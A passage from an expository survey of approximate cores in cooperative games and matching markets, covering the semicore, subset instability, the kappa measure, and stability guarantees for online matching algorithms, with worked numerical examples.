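If two groups never lose by merging, the semicore is non-empty exactly when the amounts that each player adds to the cost of the others total no more than c(N). In the earlier example of three hospitals, each adds $4 million to the $5 million that the other two would pay without it. The total of 12 is more than the full cost of 9, so the semicore is empty. The smallest subsidy that makes it non-empty is

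c(N) − (sum of c(N without j) over all players j) / (n − 1).

For the hospitals this is 9 − 15/2 = 1.5, the same $1.5 million as before, because a game with three players has no coalitions of any other size.

For the farmers, the formula requires the best route for the whole group and for each group that leaves out one farmer. Finding a best route is NP-hard, but 101 routes are far fewer than the 10³⁰ or so that the full core would need. Besson Niebles and colleagues also show that the subsidy is never more than the average cost of a separate round trip, leaving out the farmer with the most expensive one. A local government can therefore use the distances to estimate the most it might have to pay, without finding any best routes.

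The semicore can still be empty. This can happen with six or more farmers when delivery distances are the same in both directions, and with four or more when they depend on the direction.

The semicore leaves out coalitions of intermediate size. Suppose six players earn 6 together, any smaller group that includes players 1, 2 and 3 earns 5, and all other groups earn nothing. Paying everyone 1 is in the semicore, because any five players get 5 and no single player could earn anything alone. But players 1, 2 and 3 receive 3 in total and could earn 5 by leaving together. The semicore is therefore a reasonable test if members can only leave or be expelled one at a time, but not if small groups can leave together.

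## The kappa-approximate core of a matching market, 2021 to 2025

The assignment game, in which buyers and sellers trade in pairs, always has a nonempty core, but no prices can make a matching stable if it falls short of the largest possible total surplus. A platform that introduces freelancers to clients may propose such a matching because it has to pair them before it knows how well they will suit each other. Since 2021 researchers have therefore studied how strong the traders' incentive is to break up a given matching at its current prices.

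The earlier market of Alice, Bob, Claire, Dori and Edward illustrates all the answers. Alice and Dori can divide a surplus of 4, Claire and Edward 5, Bob and Edward 2, and every other pair 0. Alice has traded with Dori, and Edward with Bob instead of Claire, so the market earns 6 instead of the possible 9. Each trading pair has split its surplus equally.

### The largest shortfall of any group

Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback*, proposed subset instability, the largest shortfall of any group of traders:

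I = the largest value of v(S) − x(S) over all groups S.

Here x(S) is what the members of S hold under the current matching and prices. Claire and Edward hold 4 less than they could earn together. Adding Alice and Dori leaves the shortfall at 4, because they already hold the full 4 they can earn. Adding Bob lowers it to 3, because he holds 1 and would have nobody to trade with. Subset instability is therefore 4.

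This is close to the strong epsilon-core, which caps every coalition's shortfall at the same amount, but subset instability also includes the group of all traders. In the strong epsilon-core that group is never short, because an allocation always divides the whole of v(N). A poor matching leaves less than v(N) to divide, and here the five traders together are 3 short.

This lost surplus of 3 would be a simpler measure, but it ignores prices. Suppose Claire buys from Edward after all, at a price that leaves Edward with nothing. The traders then earn the full 9, so the lost surplus is zero. But Bob and Edward both earn nothing and could earn 2 together, so the outcome is unstable and subset instability is 2. Subset instability is never smaller than the lost surplus, because all the traders together count as one of the groups.

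### The subsidy that would hold the market together

Jagadeesan and colleagues also proved that subset instability equals the smallest stabilising subsidy, which is the least money an outsider would have to add to the traders' current payoffs to remove every incentive to leave. The cost of stability is the smallest subsidy for a whole game, and it differs in letting the players divide all the money afresh. In the example, any division of 4 between Claire and Edward is enough, including giving it all to one of them.

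If every trader holds at least 0, the proof uses a second assignment game with the same traders, in which the surplus of each pair is its current shortfall, or 0 if it has none.

1. The subsidies must not be negative, and the subsidies to any buyer and seller must add up to at least that pair's shortfall. These are exactly the limits in the dual problem of the new market.
2. By duality, the smallest total subsidy equals the value of the best matching in the new market. That value is the largest sum of shortfalls over pairs that have no trader in common.
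3. No group's shortfall is larger than this. A group earns its worth by splitting into pairs, and its shortfall is at most the sum of those pairs' shortfalls, because members without a partner hold at least 0.
4. Some group reaches it. The members of the pairs in the best matching can leave together and trade in those pairs, so they are short by at least the whole sum.

The second step relies on the fact that a two-sided market never gains from part-time trades. The equality fails in the three-player pairs game, where the largest shortfall under the equal split is 1/3 but an outsider would have to pay 1/2, because each of the three overlapping pairs needs another 1/3.

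The assumption that nobody holds less than 0 is mild. A trader has a loss only if the price is above the buyer's valuation or below the seller's. Martinez and colleagues proved that moving such a price to the nearer of the two valuations never raises subset instability. If a group is short after the move, then that group together with the traders who had losses was at least as short before it.

### Learning what traders want

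Jagadeesan and colleagues needed this measure for a platform that learns by trial and error. In each round the platform chooses a matching and prices, then observes, with random noise, how much each trader valued their partner. It learns nothing about the pairs it did not match. Researchers usually judge such a learner by its regret, the total by which its choices fell short of the best ones. In this market, regret is the sum of the subset instabilities over all rounds, or equivalently the total subsidy that would have kept every trader content in every round.

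In their method, the platform keeps a range for each trader and possible partner that very probably contains the true value. It then computes a stable matching and prices as if every value were at the top of its range. The true values are usually lower, so traders may receive less than their computed payoffs. But a group that leaves can earn no more than its worth under these optimistic values, and its members' computed payoffs cover that amount. The group can therefore gain by leaving at most the total difference between its members' computed and actual payoffs, which is at most the sum of the widths of the ranges for the trades that took place. The platform observes those same trades, so the ranges that cause the regret are also the ones that shrink.

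If the platform has N traders, at most n of whom are present in any round, the total regret over T rounds grows no faster than N·√(nT), apart from a logarithmic factor. The average regret per round therefore tends to zero, and with 100 times as many rounds, the bound on that average falls to about a tenth.

*Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (2026) instead measures regret as the number of rounds in which the selected matching differs from the optimal stable one. This measure does not require monetary amounts, but a matching that misses stability by a cent adds as much regret as one that leaves half the traders without a partner.

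A shortfall in payoffs can also measure instability in markets where traders choose more than a partner. In *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*, Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025) study matched players who play a zero-sum game against each other, with payoffs unknown at the start. A player may want to change strategy as well as partner, so the paper's regret measure, matching instability, covers both kinds of deviation. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis too found a method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

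### Kappa for a matching and its prices

Martinez and colleagues set a measure based on shares beside this one based on money. An outcome is in the kappa-approximate core of the market if nobody holds less than 0 and every buyer i and seller j together hold at least a share κ of the surplus a_ij that they could earn:

x_i + x_j ≥ κ·a_ij.

For a given matching and prices, kappa is the smallest ratio (x_i + x_j)/a_ij over all pairs with a positive surplus. In the example, the ratio is 4/4 for Alice and Dori, 2/2 for Bob and Edward, and 1/5 for Claire and Edward, so kappa is 1/5.

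As in matching games on general networks, no group holds a smaller share of what it could earn than the worst pair does, because a ratio of sums is never below the smallest of the separate ratios. Alice, Claire, Dori and Edward together hold 5 of the 9 they could earn, and 5/9 lies between the two pairs' ratios of 1 and 1/5. Members without a partner hold at least 0, so they cannot lower a group's ratio. Every group S therefore holds at least κ·v(S).

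Those games always allow a kappa of at least 2/3, but that guarantee applies when the players can move money freely among themselves. In the market, money moves only between a buyer and a seller who trade, so Claire, who has no partner, gets nothing whatever the price.

### Why kappa is never above the other two measures

To compare subset instability with kappa, Martinez and colleagues turn it into a number between 0 and 1. They call it the stability index, J, and define it as

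J = 1 − I/v(N),

where v(N) is the largest total surplus that the market could earn. They also use the optimality ratio, λ, which is the total surplus of the actual matching divided by v(N) and does not depend on prices. In the example λ is 6/9 and J is 1 − 4/9, or 5/9. They proved that for any outcome in which nobody holds less than 0,

κ ≤ J ≤ λ.

The upper bound comes from the coalition of all traders. Together they hold λ·v(N) but could earn v(N), so their shortfall is (1 − λ)·v(N). The largest shortfall I is at least this much. Dividing by v(N) gives 1 − J ≥ 1 − λ, so J ≤ λ.

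For the lower bound, let S be the group with the largest shortfall. It holds at least κ·v(S), so its shortfall is at most (1 − κ)·v(S). No group can earn more than the whole market, so the shortfall is also at most (1 − κ)·v(N). Dividing by v(N) gives 1 − J ≤ 1 − κ, or κ ≤ J.

Shapley and Shubik's result that a stable outcome needs the best matching is the special case κ = 1, where λ must also be 1. The inequality extends this result to partly stable outcomes. An outcome with a κ of 0.8 earns at least 80 percent of the largest possible surplus, so limiting every pair's incentive to leave also limits how much surplus the market loses.

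The reverse is not true. Prices alone can make an efficient outcome unstable, as these five outcomes of the example market show. In all five, Alice and Dori trade and split their surplus equally.

| Who trades with Edward, and how they split | λ | I | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob; Bob gets everything | 2/3 | 5 | 4/9 | 0 |
| Bob; equal split | 2/3 | 4 | 5/9 | 1/5 |
| Bob; Edward gets everything | 2/3 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
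| Claire; Claire gets everything | 1 | 2 | 7/9 | 0 |
| Claire; Edward gets at least 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

J and κ both equal 1 exactly when no pair is short, but below 1 they can rank outcomes differently. The fourth outcome has a higher J than the third because its largest shortfall is 2 instead of 3. Its κ is 0, however, because Bob and Edward hold none of the 2 they could earn, whereas in the third outcome Claire and Edward hold 2 of the 5 they could earn.

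### Rich pairs and the stability index

The two lower measures, κ and J, can differ by almost 1. Martinez and colleagues prove this with a market of two separate pairs whose possible surpluses are, for instance, 0.99 and 0.01. Only the first pair trades. The second pair gets 0.01 less than it could earn, so λ and J are both 0.99. It earns nothing, so κ is 0. Shrinking the second pair's possible surplus towards 0 brings J arbitrarily close to 1, while κ stays at 0.

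They conclude that the stability index tends to follow the pairs with the largest surpluses. In their example, Alice's valuation of the house rises to ten billion. If only Alice and Dori trade, J is almost 1, even though Claire, Bob and Edward are left without a deal.

The same thing happens less dramatically if Bob trades with Edward at an equal split, as before, and only the surplus of Alice and Dori changes:

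| Surplus of Alice and Dori | I | λ | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.2 |
| 95 | 4 | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.2 |
| 995 | 4 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.2 |

In every row, Claire and Edward could multiply what they hold by five, whatever price Alice pays Dori. The subsidy that would stabilise the market also stays at 4. J rises only because its definition divides that subsidy by a larger total, so the bias comes from the division and not from subset instability itself. Anyone who wants to know the cost of holding the market together can use I, which is measured in money, and ignore J.

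An online platform typically has a few large clients and many small ones, so a high J may mean only that the large clients have suitable partners. Kappa weights every pair equally, so Martinez and colleagues regard it as more balanced than J, though harder to raise.

### What kappa leaves out

Kappa depends on a single pair, so it does not measure how many others are discontented or how much money they could gain. Suppose a market has 100 buyers and 100 sellers, each group numbered 1 to 100. Each buyer could earn 10 with the seller of the same number, or 6 with the next seller, where seller 1 comes after seller 100. All other pairs earn nothing.

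| Outcome, with equal splits | Ideal pairs that are short | I | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer trades with the alternative seller | 100 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 99 ideal pairs trade, and the last two traders do not | 1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Nobody trades | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under kappa, the first outcome is the most stable, and the second is no more stable than a market with no trade. Under J, however, the second outcome ranks highest by a wide margin.

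Which ranking is more useful depends on what keeps people from leaving. Kappa describes a market where anyone who leaves loses a share of the new earnings. If fees and lost custom take 40 percent, nobody gains by leaving in the first outcome, but the last two traders gain in the second. Those two only need to make a deal that nobody else wants, which puts the market in the core without loss to any other trader. In the first outcome, a buyer who returns to the ideal seller leaves two others without partners, and each of them has a reason to approach somebody else. Neither measure accounts for these effects on other traders.

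Martinez and colleagues describe kappa as a local notion of stability and subset instability as a global one. An outcome that is nearly stable for every pair is nearly stable for the market as a whole, but the converse can fail, since one pair may be very unstable in a nearly stable market. Reporting both takes little computation once the payoffs are known, because kappa requires one pass through the pairs and subset instability requires solving one assignment problem.

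### Prices set after the matching

Martinez and colleagues proved that for any fixed matching there are prices at which nobody holds less than 0 and J equals λ. No prices can do better, because J is never above λ.

They derive this from linear programming duality. A core allocation of the same market also gives such prices directly. Let y be the payoffs in a core allocation, which come from the best matching and add up to v(N).

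1. For every pair that actually trades, y_i + y_j is at least their surplus a_ij, because y is in the core.
2. The pair can therefore split a_ij so that neither gets more than their core payoff and neither gets less than 0. This fixes the price.
3. Traders without a partner hold 0, which is also no more than their core payoff.
4. An outsider could now raise everyone to their core payoff without taking money from anybody. This would make the outcome stable, and it would cost v(N) minus the surplus that the market has earned.

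The smallest stabilising subsidy is therefore at most the lost surplus. It is also at least that much, so the two are equal and J equals λ.

In the example, every core allocation pays Bob 0 and Edward at least 2, because Bob could otherwise make Edward a better offer. Bob and Edward have only 2 to split, so Edward gets exactly 2. Alice and Dori can keep any split for now. These payments lower the subsidy from 4 to 3, raise J from 5/9 to 2/3, and double κ to 2/5. So 3 of the original subsidy of 4 was due to the matching and 1 to the prices. For any outcome, λ − J is the share of the possible surplus by which better prices alone could reduce the subsidy.

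There is no similar result for κ. In the example, Edward can never hold more than 2 and Claire never holds anything, so this matching allows a κ of at most 2/5, below its λ of 2/3. κ cannot be higher because traders cannot pay people they have not traded with. If they could pool the 6 they have earned, they could pay everyone 2/3 of a core payoff. Alice, Dori and Edward would get 4/3 each, Claire 2 and Bob 0, and every pair would hold at least 2/3 of its surplus. But Claire's 2 would have to come from people she has not traded with. When two traders could earn something together and neither has a partner, κ is 0 at any prices.

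### The best kappa that a matching can support

Finding the prices with the highest κ for a given matching is a linear programme, since every condition compares a sum of payoffs with κ times a fixed number. Qin (2026), in *Fairness-Stability Trade-offs in Many-to-One Matching*, solves the version in which a firm can hire any number of workers, a team's value is the sum of its members' values to the firm, and each firm has to pay its workers out of its own output.

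Here too, only a short list of conditions needs to be checked. Qin proves that if no single firm can gain by assembling a new team, which may include some of its current workers, then no coalition of several firms can gain either, because such a coalition splits into one team per firm.

The highest kappa has an interpretation in terms of what each firm can afford. Imagine wages high enough to remove every incentive to leave, and call them z_j. Firm i would then need to pay its own workers and to keep a profit as large as the gain it could make by hiring any worker who is worth more to it than their wage:

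D_i = (sum of z_j over its own workers) + (sum of a_ij − z_j over all workers for whom this is positive).

If B_i is the firm's actual output, the firm would need D_i/B_i times that output. Changing wages lowers this ratio for one firm and raises it for another. Let Φ be the smallest value that the largest of these ratios can take. The highest kappa is then 1/Φ, and the wages that achieve it are z_j/Φ.

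Suppose worker 1 is worth 10 to firms 1 and 3, and 6 to firm 2. Worker 2 is worth 10 to firm 1, worker 3 is worth 2 to firm 3, and neither is worth anything elsewhere. The planner wants every firm to have one worker, so it sends worker 1 to firm 2. The firms produce 10, 6 and 2, a total of 18 out of a possible 22, so λ is 0.82.

If z is 9 for worker 1, 10 for worker 2 and 2 for worker 3, firm 2 needs 9, which is 1.5 times its output. Firm 3 needs 2 for its own worker and 1 for the gain it could make by hiring worker 1, a total of 3, which is also 1.5 times its output. Firm 1 needs 11, or 1.1 times its output. With a lower wage for worker 1, firm 2 would need less but firm 3 would need more, and a higher wage would do the opposite. Φ is therefore 1.5 and the highest kappa is 2/3. Worker 1 actually gets 6, everything that firm 2 produces.

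Firm 3 and workers 1 and 3 could produce 12 together. Under the planner's matching, firm 2 produces 6 and firm 3 produces 2, so this coalition can receive at most 8, which is 2/3 of 12.

Without firm 3 and its worker, the highest kappa would be 0.8, the same as λ for the two remaining firms. Firm 3 lowers it because its output is small relative to the gain it could make from hiring worker 1. Qin calls this effect congestion. Cutting one worker's wage reduces the burden on the current employer but increases it for every rival that would like to hire that worker, and a rival's ratio rises more when its output is smaller.

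Moving a single worker has a simpler effect if wages stay as they are. Only the ratios of the old and the new employer change. If the matching was the best one before the move, the new matching supports a kappa of at least

(B + d)/(B + M),

where B is the new employer's previous output, d what the worker is worth there, and M the most that the worker is worth anywhere. Sending worker 1 to firm 2, which had produced nothing, guarantees 6/10 by this formula, and resetting the wages raises it to 2/3. A firm with an output of 54 could take on the same worker with a guarantee of 60/64, or 0.94.

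Qin uses kappa to measure how much stability is lost under a fairness rule. The rule requires that no firm prefer another firm's team, without its best worker, to its own. The best matching can break this rule by concentrating talent in one firm. Suppose there are two firms, and any worker who has value to a firm is worth at least a share δ of the worker's highest value to either firm. A fair matching with a kappa of at least (1 + δ)/2 then always exists, and no higher guarantee is possible. For example, the guarantee is 0.8 when δ is 0.6. It falls as the number of firms grows, to δ when the number is unlimited.

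### Equal splits

Setting the best prices requires knowing what every pair in the market could earn. Splitting each trading pair's surplus equally requires knowing only the surplus of that pair. Martinez and colleagues proved that this simple rule always secures at least half of what the best prices would:

J ≥ λ/2.

To see why, compare equal splits with the best prices for the same matching. Under the best prices nobody gets more than the full surplus of their own trade, so an equal split gives every trader at least half of what they would have had. Let x(S) be what a group S would hold under the best prices. Under equal splits it holds at least x(S)/2, so its shortfall is at most

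v(S) − x(S)/2 = (v(S) − x(S)) + x(S)/2.

The first part is at most the lost surplus, (1 − λ)·v(N), because the best prices make J equal to λ. The second part is at most half of what the whole market has earned, λ·v(N)/2. These bounds add up to (1 − λ/2)·v(N), so J is at least λ/2.

In the example, the rule guarantees 1/3 and achieves 5/9. It does worst when one side of a trade faces competition and the other does not. Suppose Dori is the only seller, and she could earn a joint surplus of 1 with either Alice or Bob. Alice buys the house, and she and Dori split the surplus equally. The matching is the best possible, so λ is 1. But Bob and Dori together receive 1/2 and could earn 1, so J and κ are both 1/2.

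A price that gives Dori the whole surplus would make the same matching stable. If Alice were the only buyer and there were two sellers, the stable price would instead give her the whole surplus. The surplus of Alice and Dori is 1 in both markets, so someone who knows only that number cannot tell which price is stable. Any fixed split gives Alice or Dori at most 1/2, and if the competition is for that person, J is at most 1/2. An equal split is therefore the safest choice for someone who must set a price before knowing the rest of the market.

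## Stability when traders arrive one at a time, 2025

Edward sold to Bob because Claire had not yet arrived. Martinez and colleagues study, in two settings, how stable a market can be when a platform must decide each match and its price before it knows who will arrive next.

In one setting, all the sellers are present from the start and buyers arrive one at a time. Each buyer reveals on arrival how much surplus they could earn with each seller, and the platform sells them one of the remaining houses or none. In the other setting, all the traders are present, but the platform learns of possible trades one buyer-seller pair at a time and must either accept each trade at some price or reject it for good. In both settings, the benchmark is the largest total surplus achievable with full knowledge of the arrivals.

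### Three levels of guarantee

A platform can improve its chances by choosing at random, because no order of arrival is then bad for every choice it might make. But a random outcome has several kappas. (Kappa is the share of its possible surplus that the worst-treated pair holds, J the stability index, and λ the share of the possible surplus that the matching earns.)

- The worst-outcome kappa is the smallest kappa among all outcomes that can occur.
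- The expected kappa is the average of the outcomes' kappas, weighted by their probabilities.
- The kappa of expected payoffs first averages each trader's payoff over the outcomes, then computes kappa from these averages.

Suppose there are two buyers, Alice and Bob, and two sellers, Dori and Edward, and any buyer can earn a surplus of 1 with any seller. Alice trades with Dori and Bob with Edward, which maximizes the total surplus. A coin toss decides the prices. On heads, Alice and Edward each get the whole surplus of their trade, and on tails Dori and Bob do.

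| | Alice | Bob | Dori | Edward | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Expected payoffs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

After heads, Bob and Dori have nothing but could earn 1 together. After tails, the same is true of Alice and Edward. Some pair always does badly, so the expected kappa is 0, but the kappa of expected payoffs is 1 because each pair does badly only half the time.

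The worst-outcome kappa is at most the expected kappa, which is at most the kappa of expected payoffs. The second inequality holds because each pair's average ratio is at least the average of the smallest ratio. The three levels come in the same order for J. For λ, the last two levels are equal because λ is a sum of payoffs divided by a fixed number. At each level, κ ≤ J ≤ λ.

Whether stability should hold on average or in each outcome depends on when people can leave. Traders who must commit before the coin toss and care only about their average earnings have no reason to leave this market, but two of them do once they have seen the coin. The difference can fade if the same people share many random outcomes, which doesn't help someone who buys only one house. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) shows that when a group chooses public goods over T rounds,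 an allocation that is approximately in the core in expectation is very probably close to it in the realised totals too, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

### Ranking and its random prices

The best results are for markets where a seller's surplus is the same with every buyer who wants the house. Write a_j for the surplus of seller j. Richard Karp, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani introduced the Ranking algorithm in 1990 for the case where all surpluses are equal, and Gagan Aggarwal and colleagues extended it in 2011 to sellers with different surpluses. It can run as a market with random prices:

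1. Before any buyer arrives, the platform draws a random number w_j between 0 and 1 for each seller. The seller asks for a share e^(w_j − 1) of the surplus, which lies between 37 and 100 percent.
2. Each arriving buyer looks at the unsold houses they want and takes the one that leaves them the most, a_j·(1 − e^(w_j − 1)).

For any buyer i and seller j who could trade, their expected payoffs add up to at least (1 − 1/e)·a_j, or about 63 percent of their surplus. *An Economic-Based Analysis of RANKING for Online Bipartite Matching* (2018) proves this for equal surpluses, and the argument carries over to unequal ones.

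Fix the other sellers' prices, take seller j out of the market, and let u be what buyer i then gets. Now put j back. Every buyer finds the same unsold houses as before, plus possibly one more, so buyer i still gets at least u. Seller j is also sure to sell if the asking share leaves a buyer more than u. If the house is still unsold when buyer i arrives, then nothing has changed for the other houses, and j's is the best offer. So j sells at any share below 1 − u/a_j. Averaging over w_j, the seller expects at least

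a_j·(1 − u/a_j) − a_j/e = a_j − u − a_j/e,

because the integral of e^(w − 1) from 0 up to any point is its value there minus 1/e. Adding the buyer's u gives (1 − 1/e)·a_j. The exponential prices make the two u's cancel, so a buyer with good alternatives costs the seller exactly as much as the buyer gains. If u is so large that no asking share is low enough, then u alone exceeds (1 − 1/e)·a_j.

This inequality was a step towards showing that Ranking earns 63 percent of the possible surplus, and it also appears as a lemma in *Towards a Practical, Budget-Oblivious Algorithm for the Adwords Problem under Small Bids* (2021). Martinez and colleagues recognised it as a result about stability, since it means that the kappa of expected payoffs is always at least 1 − 1/e. No algorithm can guarantee a higher kappa, because none can guarantee a higher λ.

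Individual outcomes can be much worse. Suppose every possible trade has a surplus of 1. Alice arrives first and would take either Dori's or Edward's house. Bob arrives second and wants only Dori's. If Edward asks for less than Dori, Alice buys from Edward, Bob buys from Dori, and the outcome is stable. If Dori asks for less, Alice buys Dori's house, and Bob and Edward get nothing. Averaged over the random prices, the payoffs are 0.472 for Alice, 0.132 for Bob, 0.632 for Dori and 0.264 for Edward. Alice and Edward together get 0.736, the lowest total of any pair that could trade, so the kappa of expected payoffs is 0.74.

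The expected kappa is a little lower, about 0.70, but the worst-outcome kappa is 0. When both sellers ask for nearly everything, with Dori asking for slightly less, Alice pays Dori almost the whole surplus, so Alice and Edward together get almost nothing. This is rare in one such market, but it will almost certainly happen somewhere in a platform of hundreds of separate copies. Since kappa depends on the worst pair anywhere, the platform's expected kappa falls towards 0, while the kappa of expected payoffs stays at 0.74.

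### Greedy matching with equal splits

A simpler rule does better in the worst outcome. The platform gives each arriving buyer the unsold house with the largest surplus among those they want, and the two traders split that surplus equally. Kappa is then at least 1/2 in every outcome, as two cases show for any buyer i and seller j who could trade:

- If seller j has sold to anyone, j holds a_j/2.
- If seller j has not sold, the house was available when buyer i arrived. Buyer i must then have bought one with at least as large a surplus, and holds at least a_j/2.

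Either way, the pair holds at least half of a_j.

The market of Alice and Bob also shows why no rule can guarantee a kappa above 1/2. Bob might want only Dori's house or only Edward's, and the platform has to decide about Alice before it knows which. If Alice has any chance of getting the house Bob will want, the market earns 1 of a possible 2 in some outcome. If the platform never sells to Alice, the market earns at most 1. So λ is 1/2 in some outcome, and kappa is never above λ.

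Tossing a coin does not improve the expected kappa either, once there are many copies of the market. With ten copies, the platform's choices for the ten Alices can form 1,024 combinations, at least one of which has a probability of at most 1/1,024. If the ten Bobs want exactly the houses that this combination leaves free, the platform gets at least one copy wrong with a probability of at least 1,023/1,024. The expected kappa is then at most 0.5005.

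The best possible guarantees for these markets are therefore:

| | Worst outcome | Expected value | From expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1/2 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| J | 1/2 | between 1/2 and 0.632 | 0.632 |
| κ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.632 |

One entry in the table is unsettled because greedy matching secures an expected J of 1/2, while λ caps it at 0.632. Preliminary simulations by Martinez and colleagues suggest the upper figure is right, but they have no proof. The table also combines two algorithms, since Ranking achieves the 0.632 and greedy matching the 1/2, so a platform that wants both kinds of guarantee can't assume that one algorithm provides both figures in a row.

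### When surpluses vary by pair

If a house can be worth far more to one buyer than to another, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the possible surplus. *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (2026) traces this to a simple case in which a single seller receives a small offer first and may receive a much larger one later. Choosing at random doesn't help. Suppose up to 100 buyers come to Dori, each with a surplus 1,000 times that of the buyer before. Dori's chances of selling to each of them add up to at most 1, so for at least one buyer the chance is 1 percent or less. If arrivals stop at that buyer, the platform expects at most about 1 percent of what it could have earned. Because κ and J never exceed λ, no algorithm can guarantee a positive minimum for them either.

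Researchers therefore often allow the platform to undo an earlier match, an assumption called free disposal. The assumption comes from display advertising. As Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) explain in *Online Edge-Weighted Matching Beyond 0.55*, an advertiser may receive several advertising slots but pays only for the most valuable, so it loses nothing when a better slot replaces a worse one. In a housing market, however, undoing a match leaves a buyer who thought the deal was done without a house.

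With this assumption, greedy matching again earns at least half of the possible surplus in every outcome, and no algorithm can guarantee more. The best randomised algorithm known in 2025 earned 0.536 of it in expectation. Martinez and colleagues show that equal splits make J at least λ/2 at all three levels. Greedy matching therefore gives a J of at least 1/4 in every outcome, and the randomised algorithm gives at least 0.268 both in expectation and for expected payoffs. It is unknown whether better prices could raise these two figures.

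For kappa there is no guarantee at all, either in the worst outcome or in expectation. Suppose Alice arrives first and could earn 1 with Dori or with Edward. Then Bob arrives, who could earn 1,000 with whichever of the two the platform was more likely to choose for Alice, and nothing with the other. Say this is Dori, and Alice has indeed bought Dori's house. The platform has two options:

- It can turn Bob away. Bob and Dori then hold at most 1 of the 1,000 they could earn, so kappa is at most 0.001.
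- It can undo Alice's purchase and sell to Bob. Alice and Edward then hold nothing and could earn 1, so kappa is 0.

Leaving Alice without a house from the start would be no better, since she and Edward would also end up with nothing. The platform avoids this outcome only if it happened to choose Edward, which has a probability of at most 1/2. With ten copies of the market, and each Bob's preference chosen as before, the probability of avoiding it in every copy is at most 1/1,024, so the expected kappa is at most 0.002. Adding more copies and making each Bob richer can bring the expected kappa arbitrarily close to 0.

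J hardly changes in the same market. If the platform always sells to Bob and splits the surplus equally, each mistake loses 1 out of a possible 1,001, so J stays above 0.999 even when all ten copies go wrong. J mostly reflects the rich pairs, as it does when all traders arrive at once. Kappa gives equal weight to the ten Alices and the ten Bobs, so it can't be guaranteed. The platform's operator has to decide whether it is a serious failure for a buyer to lose a surplus of 1 for the sake of 1,000 elsewhere. It probably isn't if Alice can then buy the unsold house from Edward.

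### The missing case, and what followed in 2026

Martinez and colleagues leave open whether the kappa of expected payoffs has a positive guarantee in these markets. Their construction does not rule one out. If the platform tosses a fair coin for Alice and always sells to Bob, Alice and Edward complete their trade half the time, so their expected payoffs total 1/2.

In a variation, Alice can trade with any of n sellers, each for a surplus of 1. There is at least one seller whom the platform picks for her with probability at most 1/n. A rich buyer then arrives for each of the other sellers. If the platform always undoes a match in favour of a much larger surplus, Alice and the remaining seller trade only if the platform initially picked that seller, so their expected combined surplus is at most 1/n. Greedy matching does this, so it has no guarantee at this level. Any algorithm with such a guarantee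 would sometimes have to turn down a far better buyer to protect an existing match.

Two papers from November 2026 improved the matching without settling this question. Earlier work had raised the expected share of the surplus from 1/2 to 0.5086, 0.519 and then 0.5368. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi reached 0.556195, and Huang, Patton and colleagues (2026) reached 0.556297 in *Online Correlated Exponential Clocks*. Both papers link a seller's chances across arrivals, so that a seller who has missed one buyer is more likely to get the next. In Huang and colleagues' example, an advertiser will pay a dollar for at least one of two slots and has a 50% chance of getting each. With independent draws, the advertiser pays 75 cents on average. If it gets the second slot exactly when it missed the first, it always pays the dollar. With equal splits, the new algorithms raise the bound on J from 0.268 to 0.278.

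Their proofs seem close to giving an approximate core. They divide the expected surplus into credits for the two sides so that the credits of every possible pair add up to at least 0.556 times the pair's surplus. But these credits are accounting entries, not prices. A new arrival keeps its credit even if the platform later replaces it, while a buyer whose purchase the platform has undone holds nothing. To turn the credits into payoffs, the platform would have to compensate those buyers with money from other traders, which isn't allowed in an assignment game where money passes only between trading partners. So the question remains open.

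### When pairs arrive one at a time

Equal splits guarantee a J of at least λ/2 here too, and Martinez and colleagues prove that no pricing rule can improve on this factor if the platform always accepts the first pair. Their proof uses the two markets that showed why an equal split is safest. Alice and Dori arrive first and trade in both markets, and all surpluses are 1. One market also has a second buyer, Bob, who wants Dori's house, and the other has a second seller, Edward, who could sell to Alice. The platform must set Alice and Dori's price, perhaps at random, before it knows which market it is in.

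Random prices do not help, because either Alice or Dori still expects at most 1/2. If Dori does, the second and last pair to arrive is Bob and Dori. If Alice does, that pair is Alice and Edward. The matching is the best possible in both cases, so λ is 1, but J is at most 1/2 even for expected payoffs. J can't be higher at the other two levels.

A stable price depends on what Alice and Dori could each get elsewhere, which Sharon Rochford called their threat levels in a 1984 paper. When pairs arrive one by one, both threat levels can change after the sale. When only buyers arrive one by one, most of a buyer's alternatives are visible when the buyer arrives, and mainly the seller's are still to come. Martinez and colleagues propose formally studying how bargaining power shifts as more traders arrive.

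The proof does not cover platforms that sometimes reject the first pair, although doing so can increase surplus. *Improved Bounds for Online Matching with Random Edge Arrivals* (Feng, Li and Yang, 2026) studies pairs with equal surpluses that arrive at random times. Its algorithm rejects some early pairs and guarantees 0.5535 of the possible surplus in two-sided markets, compared with 1/2 for accepting every available pair.

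For stability, the comparison is reversed. If the platform accepts every pair whose members are both free, at least one member of every possible pair ends up trading. With equal surpluses and equal splits, that member holds half of what the pair could earn, so κ is at least 1/2 in every outcome, and so is J. If the platform rejects a pair and neither trader trades with anyone else, both hold nothing and κ is 0.

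## Approximate cores where payoffs cannot be transferred, 2018 to 2026

Kappa, subset instability and the epsilon-cores compare the total a coalition's members hold with the total they could earn. This assumes that members who gain can compensate members who lose. A patient's transplant or a voter's enjoyment of a park cannot be transferred this way. In such cases a coalition leaves only if every member gains, so any threshold has to apply to each member's gain rather than the coalition's total.

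### Totals and individual gains

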